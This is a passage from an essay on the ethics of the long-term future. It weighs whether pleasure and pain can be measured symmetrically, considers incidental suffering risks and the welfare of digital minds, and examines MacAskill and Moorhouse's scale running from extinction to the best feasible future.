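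A perfect brain scanner wouldn't solve the problem either. Before using it to measure happiness, we would have to decide which brain processes amount to twice as much happiness as others, which is what we wanted to learn from the scanner.

### Counting the smallest differences

One serious proposal for a unit came from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who suggested in 1881 counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that someone can perceive. A person 20 such steps above neutral would have 20 units of pleasure. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a classical utilitarian, extends the idea to differences that people notice only indirectly. If someone can't tell state A from B, or B from C, but finds C worse than A, Tännsjö concludes that B lies between A and C and that the smaller steps count too.

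Knutsson praises the clarity of this proposal but doesn't think it measures what matters. Adam may perceive twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob because he makes finer distinctions, not because he suffers twice as badly. Tännsjö accepts that his view gives more weight to people with greater sensibility, and says this isn't objectionable if pleasure and displeasure are what matter.

The disagreement may not make much practical difference among humans, but it matters more when someone optimizes for the number of steps. An engineer who wanted as many steps as possible per joule might build minds that register a million tiny gradations of mild discomfort. Knutsson suggests that we might see such a machine as cheating, since it wouldn't seem to suffer especially severely.

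The steps might also differ in size. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, from the consciousness research group QRI, explains Weber's law, according to which people notice a stimulus getting stronger only when it grows by a certain fraction. If the fraction is 10%, it takes a little over seven steps to go from a strength of 1 to 2, and the same number from 100 to 200. If pain itself behaves like this, counting steps would treat the two increases as equal, though the second adds a hundred times as much pain.

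Counting steps also doesn't establish that one step of pleasure equals one step of pain. A utilitarian can stipulate that they are equal, but then H = D depends on that stipulation as well as on engineering.

### Large sums of weak feelings

H and D are totals per joule, so they don't show how strong any single feeling is. Suppose one design uses 100 joules to give a single mind 100 units of ecstasy. Another uses the same energy to give 1,000 minds 0.2 units of mild contentment each, for a total of 200. The second design is the better hedonium, though none of its minds feels anything intense. Dolorium might likewise consist of a vast number of faint irritations.

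Knutsson points out that H could therefore equal D even if pain can be much more intense than pleasure. Pleasure and pain could also have equally intense peaks, with peak pleasure taking ten times as much energy to reach. So Shulman and Bostrom's claim that designers could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains wouldn't establish that H equals D, and the horror of torture doesn't refute that equality.

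The distinction matters most to people who give priority to extreme suffering. They might worry much more about one planet of torture than about a galaxy of faint irritations, even if the galaxy contains more dolors.

### Does the unit already contain a moral judgement?

Shulman recognized that measuring pleasure and pain involves some moral assumptions, but he thought symmetry still seemed to hold if we use data such as agents' choices and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, that a feeling involves. Knutsson asks how such data could support H = D. To compare how many neurons a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain require, we first need to know what the units are. Data on choices have the further problem that we can observe only the choices of evolved animals.

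Some philosophers doubt that a morally neutral unit exists. James Griffin suggested that judging amounts of happiness and unhappiness to be equal may sometimes be no different from being indifferent to a situation that combines them. Thomas Hurka describes an objector for whom "this pain is more intense than that pleasure" just means that the pain is more evil than the pleasure is good. Knutsson largely agrees with the objector. On this view, two people could agree on every physical fact about a machine and still disagree about whether H = D. For example, someone who would accept a minute of torture for a year of bliss would assign different numbers to the same experiences than someone who would refuse the torture for any amount of bliss.

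Classical utilitarians and those who give pain extra weight normally agree on how much pain there is and disagree about how much it matters. We can't distinguish them this way if the unit already includes the weight. Shulman proposed distinguishing them by the trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson replied that this mixes moral disagreements with factual ones. Someone who demands ten joules of hedonium to make up for one joule of dolorium might think pain matters ten times as much, or might weigh pleasure and pain equally and believe that D is ten times H.

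In his main reply, Vinding grants, for the sake of argument, that we can measure intensity and that the best pleasure is as intense as the worst suffering, but he argues that it still doesn't follow that bliss can make up for agony. He says preventing suffering is urgent, whereas a being who would have been happy but never exists isn't missing anything. He adds that if equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out, it would in theory be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. Defenders of symmetry often answer that nobody should do this in practice, but Vinding thinks the theoretical implication is bad enough.

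Tomasik gives a simpler test, in which pressing a button would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss roughly equal in strength. If equal amounts cancel out, we should press it. Tomasik finds it obvious that we shouldn't, and suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he had no survey data. One of his reasons is that a person under extreme torture would give up all future pleasure to make it stop. But his readers pointed out that someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of future suffering to make it continue. Momentary preferences therefore don't favor the suffering-focused side unless we have some other reason to give priority to the tortured mind's preference. Tomasik admits that he is taking a stand, and says there is no impartial point from which to judge such trades.

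These moral arguments don't affect H = D, since they concern how much each unit matters. Vinding also discusses a view that would change H itself. Some Epicureans hold that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If so, an engineer would have nothing above neutral to maximize, and H would be zero. In support of a similar view, Vinding cites experienced meditators, including one who reports many states of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive good. This evidence is interesting but not strong, because plenty of other people look inward and think that joy is more than relief. Vinding would answer that evolution may have biased them. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's suggestion that humans have an "existence bias", a drive to go on living at almost any price, which could make us too ready to believe that happiness outweighs suffering. But evolution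 could have skewed our judgement in either direction, so appealing to it doesn't settle who is right.

### Who would build either?

A physically possible optimizer already has the perfect design and can use every joule. If units of pleasure and pain exist, H = D is a reasonable default, because the two seem to need similar machinery and we have no good evidence that physics favors either. But what would count as hedonium is somewhat uncertain. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that a process's symbols have meaning only if they correspond to things in reality, so copying descriptions of happy states might not create genuine happiness. If genuine happiness requires contact with a real environment, providing one would probably take energy and lower H. It is unclear whether this would lower D by as much.

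A technologically likely optimizer has to find the design first, and H and D leave out that effort. Knutsson notes that pain-producing hardware might be cheaper or easier to create than pleasure-producing hardware, even if both run equally well. There is some reason to expect this, because an engineer who started from animal brains would find severe pain already there, but would have to remove boredom, tolerance and the other limits on pleasure.

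If hedonium and dolorium differ only in how much work they take to develop, the difference matters less in a larger project. Suppose both yield one unit per joule, but developing hedonium takes 60 joules and developing dolorium takes 10. With 100 joules, a builder could produce 40 units of pleasure or 90 of pain. With a million joules, the builder could produce 999,940 or 999,990. One-time design work could therefore make a big difference to a small group but almost none to a civilization that fills galaxies, unless the work is so demanding that nobody does it. Needs that recur with every machine, such as scarce materials, would matter at any scale.

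Demand for hedonium and dolorium probably matters more than the resources needed to make them. Hardly anyone would want dolorium for its own sake. Nearly everyone wants to be happy, but they don't necessarily want hedonium. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to human minds could destroy personal identity or other things we value about ourselves. New digital minds would avoid this problem, but someone would have to care enough to make them blissful. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik doubts that our "robot descendants" would be altruistic enough to build minds that run on differing degrees of bliss, even if such minds are possible. A likely civilization might therefore make very little hedonium or dolorium, and cause most of its suffering as a by-product of other goals.

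Rivalry gives people a reason to produce suffering they don't want for its own sake, since they might gain leverage by threatening to harm minds that an opponent cares about. If pleasure and pain are near mirror images, a civilization that learned to make hedonium would also have learned much about how to make dolorium, and its rivals could copy that knowledge. But even a group that carried out its threats might not care much about D. It would want whatever suffering the opponent would give up the most to prevent, which could be a few recognizable people in agony rather than a huge number of faint irritations.

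Vinding suggests that competition could also keep pain stronger than pleasure. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it might help future minds compete too, including minds designed to be as motivated as possible. This is a good reason not to assume that designers will remove the imbalance just because they can, but its strength depends on whether pleasure could motivate equally well. If a drop from great bliss to mild bliss could make a mind react as quickly as pain does, pain would give no advantage. Tomasik has looked into why animals have both pleasure and pain, and says he remains very confused.

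None of these considerations about builders and rivals changes H or D. They change how much energy goes to each product. With E for a civilization's energy, and h and d for the shares that go to hedonium and dolorium, the formula for the value of a future reduces to this balance of pleasure over pain:

E × (h·H − d·D)

If H = D, this simplifies to E × H × (h − d). The table uses invented shares and sets E × H at 100.

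| Who controls the energy | h | d | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect optimizer of happiness | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| A perfect optimizer of suffering | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| A mixed civilization with a few hedonium enthusiasts | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| The same civilization in a conflict where threats fail | 1% | 3% | −2 |

H equals D in every row, so we can't infer which row to expect from their being equal. Knowing that the rates were unequal wouldn't be enough to infer this either. Even if H were a thousand times D, these two uses would produce more pain than pleasure in a future where nobody built hedonium and one group carried out a threat.

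## Would a civilization that does not want suffering still cause it?

A civilization can produce a great deal of suffering even if nobody wants it or threatens anyone with it. Baumann calls this an incidental s-risk. It arises when the most efficient way to get something causes suffering, and the people who use it either don't care or would prefer a painless method but won't accept a less efficient one. He calls an s-risk agential when someone intends the harm. Animal suffering on many distant planets would be a natural s-risk if the animals had evolved there, but an incidental one if humans had taken them there.

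Baumann worries less about natural s-risks because nobody has seen any sign that life is common elsewhere. Agential s-risks often arise from conflict. Incidental suffering can occur without alien life or conflict, so a technologically likely optimizer could cause it even if it had the whole accessible universe to itself.

### The argument from laziness

There is a fairly simple argument that this won't happen. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (2017), Ben West sets out reasoning he heard from an anonymous friend, who persuaded him to stop expecting a bad future. It goes roughly like this:

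1. People are mostly lazy, and few of them are cruel.
2. So there will be suffering in the future only where it saves people effort.
3. The most efficient ways of solving problems don't seem to require suffering.
4. So better technology will move people towards methods without it.
5. Most people will also make a small effort to reduce suffering.
6. Technology will make the necessary effort smaller.
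7. So the future will contain less net suffering.
8. So the future will be good.

West supports the third step with examples from farming. Farmers used to work horses and mules hard, and then they bought trucks. Slavery persists because, for now, human labor always comes from someone who is conscious. But harvesting cocoa doesn't require consciousness, and a robot could eventually do it more cheaply. For the fifth step, he notes that some shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slavery, while no group of shoppers seeks out chocolate made with it.

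The last two steps are the weakest. Things could keep improving forever and still level off at a negative total. Baumann, replying to West, also pointed out that the share of suffering can fall while the amount rises. If the share of minds in misery drops to a hundredth of what it was while the population grows a millionfold, there are 10,000 times as many miserable minds. West clarified that he meant net suffering, which answers the objection only for someone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering.

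Tomasik worried instead that if efficient methods remove suffering by removing consciousness, they remove happiness too. A cocoa-picking robot that feels nothing raises the value-efficiency of cocoa farming from negative to zero, but that value-efficiency can't rise above zero unless someone wants to create happiness. West thought this still favored optimism, since futures with alien values would be roughly neutral and futures with human values would be good. Tomasik put the chance of very alien values at perhaps more than 80%, and thought such futures were about as likely to be bad as good. That makes the chance of a bad future at least 40%, though he granted that the expected value could still be positive by the standards of most of West's readers.

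### Was factory farming a passing stage?

Meat production is the obvious counterexample. American farms kill about ten billion land animals a year, more than 30 for every person in the country, and West thinks most of them probably have lives not worth living. Technology made this worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outside some of the time to prevent vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep chickens indoors for life, and antibiotics let them pack the birds so tightly that an average chicken now has about 67 square inches of space, less than a sheet of paper. These changes made farming more efficient, and nobody made them in order to hurt chickens.

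West replies that this is temporary, because once companies can grow meat from cells more cheaply than farmers can raise animals, the easiest option will also be the humane one. He admits that people might resist such meat as unnatural, much as some now resist genetically modified crops.

He may well be right about meat, but it is less clear that meat, mules and slavery support the general claim in the third step. Trucks are more efficient than mules because mules get tired, eat when they are idle and can pull only so much. Trucks would have replaced mules even if mules felt nothing. These workers were inefficient because of their bodies, and suffering happened to come with the bodies. A digital worker wouldn't have the same physical limits whether or not it could suffer, so these examples give us little reason to expect that engineers will prefer workers that can't suffer.

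Calling factory farming a stage also leaves open what the next stage will be. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large new source of human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, even though moral progress did happen. The argument works only if harmful practices die out faster than new ones start, and better technology ends some harmful practices while creating others.

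### Simulations, wildlife and energy

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) lists several new practices that could cause suffering. Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate is a guess and leaves out happiness, so someone who thinks happiness can compensate for suffering could accept it and still favor settlement.

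Simulations are one of his main examples. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, including animals that die in pain soon after birth. Military planners might simulate whole battles because the details affect who wins. Wei Dai, in a comment on West's essay, imagined someone who wants to play a historical character in a realistic world, where the easiest way to fill that world might be with conscious people. A painless substitute is harder to find here than on a farm, because the user wants to observe or meet the minds themselves. One might still work for games, where a character only has to act hurt, but it would be harder to find one for research on how minds respond to pain.

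The spread of wildlife doesn't fit the argument from laziness either. Some people think humanity has a duty to seed the galaxy with life, and they would do it out of benevolence. Laziness might help here, because making a barren planet habitable would take thousands of years and digital minds wouldn't need it. Tomasik therefore thinks terraforming may not matter much, although small capsules of microbes would be easier to send. Still, a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with animals adds as much expected wildlife as there is on Earth today. There is also no lazy way to fix the problem afterwards. Cheap substitutes can replace farmed chickens, but helping wild animals would take a large coordinated effort, and many environmentalists and even many ethical vegans oppose interfering with nature.

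Tomasik's most general argument is about energy. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's light, and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's. A civilization that captured the rest could run vastly more minds than nature does. Even if it also rescued every suffering animal on every planet it reached, he thinks it would increase total suffering unless suffering was extremely rare among its own minds. West would expect suffering among those minds to be rare. So the answer depends heavily on whether the most useful minds can do without suffering, which is partly a question about how to train them.

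### Chocolate and coal

A thought experiment about a robot shows how a designer who doesn't want to hurt anything could still use punishment. The robot collects trash and is equally likely to bring home 10, 11 or 13 pieces on any day. Its owner trains it with chocolates, which it likes, and lumps of coal, which it dislikes as much as it likes chocolates. Each chocolate or lump costs $1. The robot learns from the differences between what it gets for each result, so the owner can choose which result gets nothing. In the table, negative numbers are lumps of coal.

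| Scheme | 10 pieces | 11 pieces | 13 pieces | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chocolate for every piece | 10 | 11 | 13 | $11.33 |
| A chocolate for every piece above 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | $1.33 |
| Payment counted from 11 pieces | −1 | 0 | 2 | $1.00 |

The robot learns the same thing under all three schemes, and the cheapest one includes coal. In general, the cheapest zero point is the median result, because as the zero moves towards the median, it moves closer to more results than it moves away from.

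Whether the robot has a good life then depends on the pattern of its results. Its average payment is +1/3, so it does slightly better than neutral. If it instead brings home 10, 12 or 13 pieces, the median is 12, the payments are −2, 0 and +1, and the average is −1/3. The owner still spends $1 a day, and so has no financial reason to notice the difference.

The example assumes that strong signals take more energy than weak ones. In ordinary software they don't, since storing the number −2 takes as much energy as storing 0 or 2. A designer would then gain nothing from punishment, and even a slight preference for happy robots would be enough reason to avoid it. But if stronger feelings take more energy, as measures of pleasure and pain per joule assume, a designer who cares only about cost has a reason to keep both positive and negative signals close to zero. Avoiding coal in the first example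 costs an extra 33 cents a day. A considerate owner would probably pay that for one robot, but might hesitate to pay it for each of a trillion.

There may be another reason to build in something like pain. *On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025) compared simple learning agents in simulated grid worlds and found that those with separate systems for pain and pleasure did better in changing environments than those that treated avoiding pain as part of seeking reward. This is some evidence against the third step of West's argument, but only if a separate pain system would have to hurt.

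### Does a reward have to be felt?

A negative number in a training program isn't obviously painful. The same behavior fits more than one neutral point, as in Tomasik's learning program, so we can't tell from the sign alone how an agent feels, if it feels anything.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin proposes some conditions for an experience to feel good or bad. Besides being conscious, it must pick out something, such as a current action or an imagined situation, and motivate a response that treats that thing as good or bad, such as continuing or stopping. In a simple neural network, the reward arrives only after the network has processed its input, so it changes the network's connections for next time but not how the network handled that input. On Butlin's account, then, the reward doesn't give the network a good or bad experience of the input.

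Even after training, some models receive records of past rewards as input and use them to decide what to do next. AlphaGo evaluates possible future positions while it plays Go, without any further training. Butlin suggests that evaluations like these might be felt, if the system is conscious. If he is right, we can't assume that any suffering would end when training does, and a civilization would probably run many more copies of a mind after training than during it.

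Recent experiments on language models have looked for states that work like pleasure and pain. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to navigate a maze of emotionally neutral emojis, rewarding them for reaching some and punishing them for reaching others. They then extracted the pattern of internal activity that went with punishment and added it to a model doing unrelated tasks. The model expressed less confidence, refused more often and used more negative language. The same thing happened in models that had never seen the maze. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that models report fairly consistent preferences among conversations, with a zero point between good and bad, and try to end the bad ones when they can.

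Williams (2026) reviews this work in *Do bots feel bad?* and accepts that the researchers found real internal states that vary in strength and respond predictably to events. But he argues that the same results could come from preferences, from judgements about what is valuable, or from a model tracking how a character feels. An actor can know that her character is in agony without being in pain herself. Even a state that worked exactly like pain would have to be conscious to be suffering in the ordinary sense. Efficient learners may need signals that work like punishment, but nobody has shown that these signals have to be painful, so the third step of West's argument is still open.

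### Who would look after digital minds?

If some digital minds can suffer, their treatment will depend partly on whether people notice and care. One of West's readers thought he had the causation backwards. The reader believed that concern for animals led people to develop cultured meat, and that changing moral views did more than industry to end American slavery. If so, technology will mostly help those whom people already care about, and people may find it harder to sympathize with software than with a chicken.

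In an interview recorded in November 2025, Robert Long, who founded the AI welfare organization Eleos AI, told 80,000 Hours that humans are bad at caring about minds unlike their own, especially when they can profit from not caring. He called the comparison with factory farming useful but limited. Unlike chickens, AI systems might be able to argue for better conditions, and developers might be able to redesign them to enjoy the conditions they have.

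Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts what they expected in the decade after the first conscious computer system, assuming it comes from machine learning by 2040. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), their median estimate of digital minds' overall welfare was 5, and 20% expected it to be negative. The optimists thought happier minds might be more productive and easier to sell, and that some might be able to change their own unpleasant states. The pessimists expected companies to optimize for usefulness and thought training might hurt.

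Some of the other answers weigh against this mild optimism. The median expert thought that people would create only 37% of digital minds on purpose, and people can't design a mind to be happy if they don't know they are making it. The experts also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could benefit or suffer, and they expected only about half of citizens to support basic protection from harm. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably oversampled people who take digital minds seriously. Ten years is also very short compared with the future of a galaxy, although early habits could last.

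### What a painless method is worth

An optimizer for welfare would avoid these harms by definition, but an optimizer for output would give up a painful method only if the pain reduced output, for instance because miserable workers make mistakes. The usual example is an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips. Tomasik expects that such an AI would still have a use for scientists, experiments and a large robot workforce, and that it might cause more or less suffering than a humane AI.

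A future civilization will probably be somewhere in between. Suppose it will pay up to 5% extra to avoid suffering. It would then switch to a painless method that costs 3% more, but not to one that costs 10% more. West's fifth and sixth steps amount to a prediction that technology will push the extra cost below what people will pay. That seems plausible for many products, but less so where the suffering is part of what the buyer wants, or where rivals will undercut anyone who pays more.

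How much the remaining cases matter depends on their value-efficiency. Let ordinary uses be worth g per unit of resources and harmful ones −d. In the formula for the value of a future, the harm cancels the good when the harmful share reaches

g / (g + d)

If g is 0.01 and d is 1, the harmful share needed to cancel out the good is about 1%. A civilization could put 99% of its resources to mildly good use and still produce zero net value. If g is 0.5 instead, the harmful share would have to reach a third.

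A d of 1 is probably too high for incidental suffering, though. It would make the harmful use as bad per unit of resources as the best use is good, and nobody designing a worker or a simulation is trying to produce as much pain as possible. With g at 0.01 and d at 0.05, the break-even share rises to about 17%. If a few people also put 1% of all resources into the best possible use, it rises to about 33%, because resources produce much more happiness when that is the goal than they produce suffering by accident. Giving suffering ten times the weight would lower that last figure to about 4%.

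## Which best future should real prospects be measured against?

The mixed society in the first worked example scored 4.94, against 100 for a perfect optimizer with the same resources. That looks like a dismal failure, but it might look like a great success compared with what civilizations usually achieve. So we need to decide what counts as a likely future's potential before we can say how much of that potential it would waste.

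*No Easy Eutopia*, the essay that introduced the concept of the best feasible future, gives the most careful answer so far. It is part of *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill assign a value of 0 to near-term extinction that leaves no morally valuable successor to humanity, and 1 to a best feasible future. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, so the chance of doing better is about one in 10,000. A mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" more than 0.9.

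To value a future between extinction and a best feasible future, we find the probability p at which having that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. If p is 30%, the future is worth 0.3. This works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, so the scale can't represent a view on which some futures are incomparable.

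Moorhouse and MacAskill's main test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond, all of them wonderfully happy and free. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would surely prefer this to a gamble with a 60% chance of something even better and a 40% chance of extinction. If that preference is correct, the common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.6 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the better future is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the intuition is probably mistaken and the true figure could be close to zero.

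The benchmark is a future humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well, rather than the physical maximum. It is called "eutopia" because "utopia" suggests something perfect and out of reach. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, notes that a future could therefore in principle be worth more than the benchmark's value of 1.

They also avoid defining it by the reader's own forecast, and instead use the forecast of someone much better informed than we are, who still can't predict the results of chaotic processes. If the reader's forecast defined the benchmark, readers could never discover that they had misjudged how good the best feasible future is, because their current estimate would be right by definition. The benchmark would also move whenever prospects improved, so someone who doubled the value of every possible future would seem to have achieved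 nothing, because the 99.99th percentile would have doubled too. The *Supplement* is looser and refers to "your probability distribution", although it holds the benchmark fixed when it compares actions.

Nobody has the better-informed forecast, and the benchmark can depend heavily on details of it that we are unlikely to know. Suppose only two futures are possible: the perfect optimizer's, worth 100, and the mixed society's, worth 4.94. If the perfect optimizer has a one-in-1,000 chance, its future is the best feasible one, and the mixed society scores about 0.05 measured against it. If its chance is one in 100,000, its future falls outside the 99.99th percentile, so the mixed society becomes the best feasible future and scores 1, though nothing about it has changed. A realistic forecast would include many futures between these two, so the change would be less abrupt. But whether the benchmark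 is close to the physical maximum would still depend on how likely a nearly perfect optimizer is.

In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum summary of the essay, a reader called OscarD raised the related worry that, on an extreme enough moral view, most of the value of the future might lie in the best 0.01% of outcomes. For example, a one-in-100,000 chance of a future a billion times better than the benchmark would add 10,000 to the expected value, on a scale where 1 is supposed to mean an exceptionally good future.

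### What makes the target narrow?

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an island. *No Easy Eutopia* is about the size of the island, and another essay covers whether anyone will steer towards it. To estimate the size, they imagine the futures we might get if humanity survives and nobody tries any harder than today to bring about whatever is best. If fewer than about 1% of those futures, weighted by probability, would be mostly great according to a moral view, the island is small and they call the view "fussy". They call a view "easygoing" if the island is large.

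One reason to expect a narrow target is that a single mistake could waste most of a future's value. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of good experiences, satisfied preferences or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. This disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education help people on all three accounts. A civilization that can design minds would have to choose between the accounts. If it filled its galaxies with blissful machines that had no knowledge or friendships, a hedonist might think it had done almost perfectly, while someone who values friendship might think it had wasted nearly all of the future's value.

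The treatment of digital minds is another example. If people can own digital minds and do what they like with them, those minds might be much worse off than they could have been. But if digital minds get full voting rights, they could soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance. There is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would accept.

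The inhabitants might not notice the mistake either. If a civilization settles only one galaxy and leaves the rest empty, its people can still be perfectly content.

To show how one flaw can do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

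Nearly all of this comes from multiplying the scores. If we averaged the same five scores instead, about 62% of futures would be worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.99th percentile, compared with about 0.6% when we multiply them. Multiplication is an assumption of the model, so we need some other reason to think that values multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer an analogy with individual lives. Someone with good friends, interesting work and plenty of money may still have a life much closer to the median than to the best if they also have severe depression. That is plausible for one person, but it is less clear that a galaxy of happy people would lose most of its value if it lacked diversity.

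Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments on the forum summary that extreme fragility would also make the future hard to improve. If value depends on a great many factors, we could fix one and still get most of the others wrong. Moving from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but it gains far less than protecting a civilization that would reach the optimum if it survived. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with 100 factors, but thought it might not be with five. Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated would help, even if none of them improved on average. In the five-factor model, if all the scores always rose and fell together, the expected value would be one-sixth instead of one thirty-second.

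### Linear views need the right use of nearly everything

On a linear view, a civilization's future can be mostly great only if it controls most of the accessible resources. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, if nobody else put the other galaxies to good use.

It also has to use them well, because value-efficiency is probably fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite two writers as evidence that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. They doubt that either man would have made the trade. In one survey, more than half of respondents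 said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

MacAskill is more cautious in a later paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), which considers the stronger claim that the best uses of resources are over 1,000 times as efficient as the average of the other uses that do some good. In their view, this doesn't follow merely from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, since arrangements that are rare among the possibilities can still be likely to occur, as wings and aircraft show. The claim depends on how the best uses compare with what future people would probably do.

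MacAskill and Assadi find evidence both ways on whether the best possible experiences would be far better than the best we have now, and they end up agnostic. Perceived intensity often grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that experiences vary less than reports of ecstasy imply. Most people would also probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If those people are right, the best possible experience is less than 1,000 times as good as the best we have now. But people may be bad at imagining experiences that no human brain can have.

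This agnosticism doesn't much weaken the claim that linear views are fussy, because a much smaller gap is enough to support it. Suppose a civilization uses every accessible galaxy in the ordinary way. Its future is mostly great if ordinary uses are 60% as efficient as the best feasible use, but not if they are 40% as efficient. A factor of three between the best uses and the ordinary ones is enough to make the target narrow, provided that few civilizations would find the best uses without looking for them. But the difference between a factor of three and a factor of 1,000 is crucial to how much value civilizations would lose by missing the best uses.

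### Bounded views and the one bad star

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on value makes a near-best future easier to reach only on a particular kind of bounded view. On that kind of view, a civilization could get close to the ceiling without using every galaxy, or without using them very efficiently.

Suppose first that the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see and may contain vast numbers of other civilizations. Whatever humanity does would then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range a smooth value curve is almost straight. Twice the resources would produce about twice the added value, so in practice the view would be as fussy as a linear one.

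To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. It also has to be low enough that the accessible resources could bring us near it. If it is too high for that, we are again on the straight part of the curve.

The result then depends on how the view combines goods and bads. It can count them separately, applying one bounded function to the goods and another to the bads, then adding the results. Or it can count them jointly, subtracting the bads from the goods and then applying a single bounded function to the difference. A simple example is the function x/(1+x), with a matching negative curve for bads. One unit is a star system as good as a common-sense utopia, or one that is equally bad, and the accessible universe has about 10^22 stars.

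| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| One good star, the rest empty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every star good | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| One star bad, every other star good | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 60% of stars good, 40% bad | about 0 | almost 1 |
| Half good, half bad | 0 | 0 |
| Half good, half bad, plus one more good star | about 0 | 0.5 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, one bad star among 10^22 is enough to stop the future from being mostly great, because the goods are so close to their ceiling that all the other stars can't make up for it. This is proportional to spending four-millionths of a cent of today's roughly $400 trillion in world wealth on something harmful. Even less would be enough if bads weigh more than goods or if their disvalue has no limit. On this kind of view, it is easy to produce enough good, but the target is still narrow because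 the future must contain almost nothing bad.

Counting goods and bads together makes the target broad. So a bounded view is easygoing if its ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, is low enough to approach, and limits the balance of goods over bads rather than each separately.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. In the last two rows of the table, for example, adding a single good star to a universe of equal goods and bads takes it from no better than extinction to mostly great. The row above them seems even harder to accept. There, 40% of all stars are given over to suffering, which is an enormous s-risk, yet joint counting still rates the future as very close to perfect. Views about the difference humanity makes can also favor one option over another that has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value in the universe, and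 a better chance of reaching some levels.

OscarD suggested avoiding the sudden jump by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star would then barely change the average. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view like this and that it does avoid the jump. But it would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

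He thought so because very bad futures don't seem to have a corresponding limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the whole Solar System supports beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can accept this future or take a gamble that will probably make it ten times larger but might painlessly end civilization first. Someone who thought the larger version was barely worse would take the gamble for even a slight chance of ending civilization. It seems more plausible that ten times as many tortured beings is about ten times as bad. In that case, if a common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling on good, a universe devoted to suffering could be over 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a one-in-10^22 chance of that universe would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

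These objections make easygoing views less attractive but don't refute them. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that an easygoing view is hard to build, but they don't show that the alternatives are more plausible. Linear views also have implications that most people reject, such as that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that when we average over moral views, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future should count for more on an unbounded view than on a bounded one, though they don't claim to know the right way to compare. In one of their examples, someone gives equal credence to three views: an unbounded one, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded ones, on which it is worth 0.8. If the gap counts equally on all three, merely because each scale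 runs from 0 to 1, the average is about 0.53 and the utopia barely counts as mostly great. Giving the gap more weight on the unbounded view makes the averaged verdict fussy again. Equal weighting would also mean that when astronomers learned, around the 1920s, that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, they should have given linear views less than a billionth of their former weight, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

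### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill uses the scale to compare two ways of helping the future. Surviving, or S, is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

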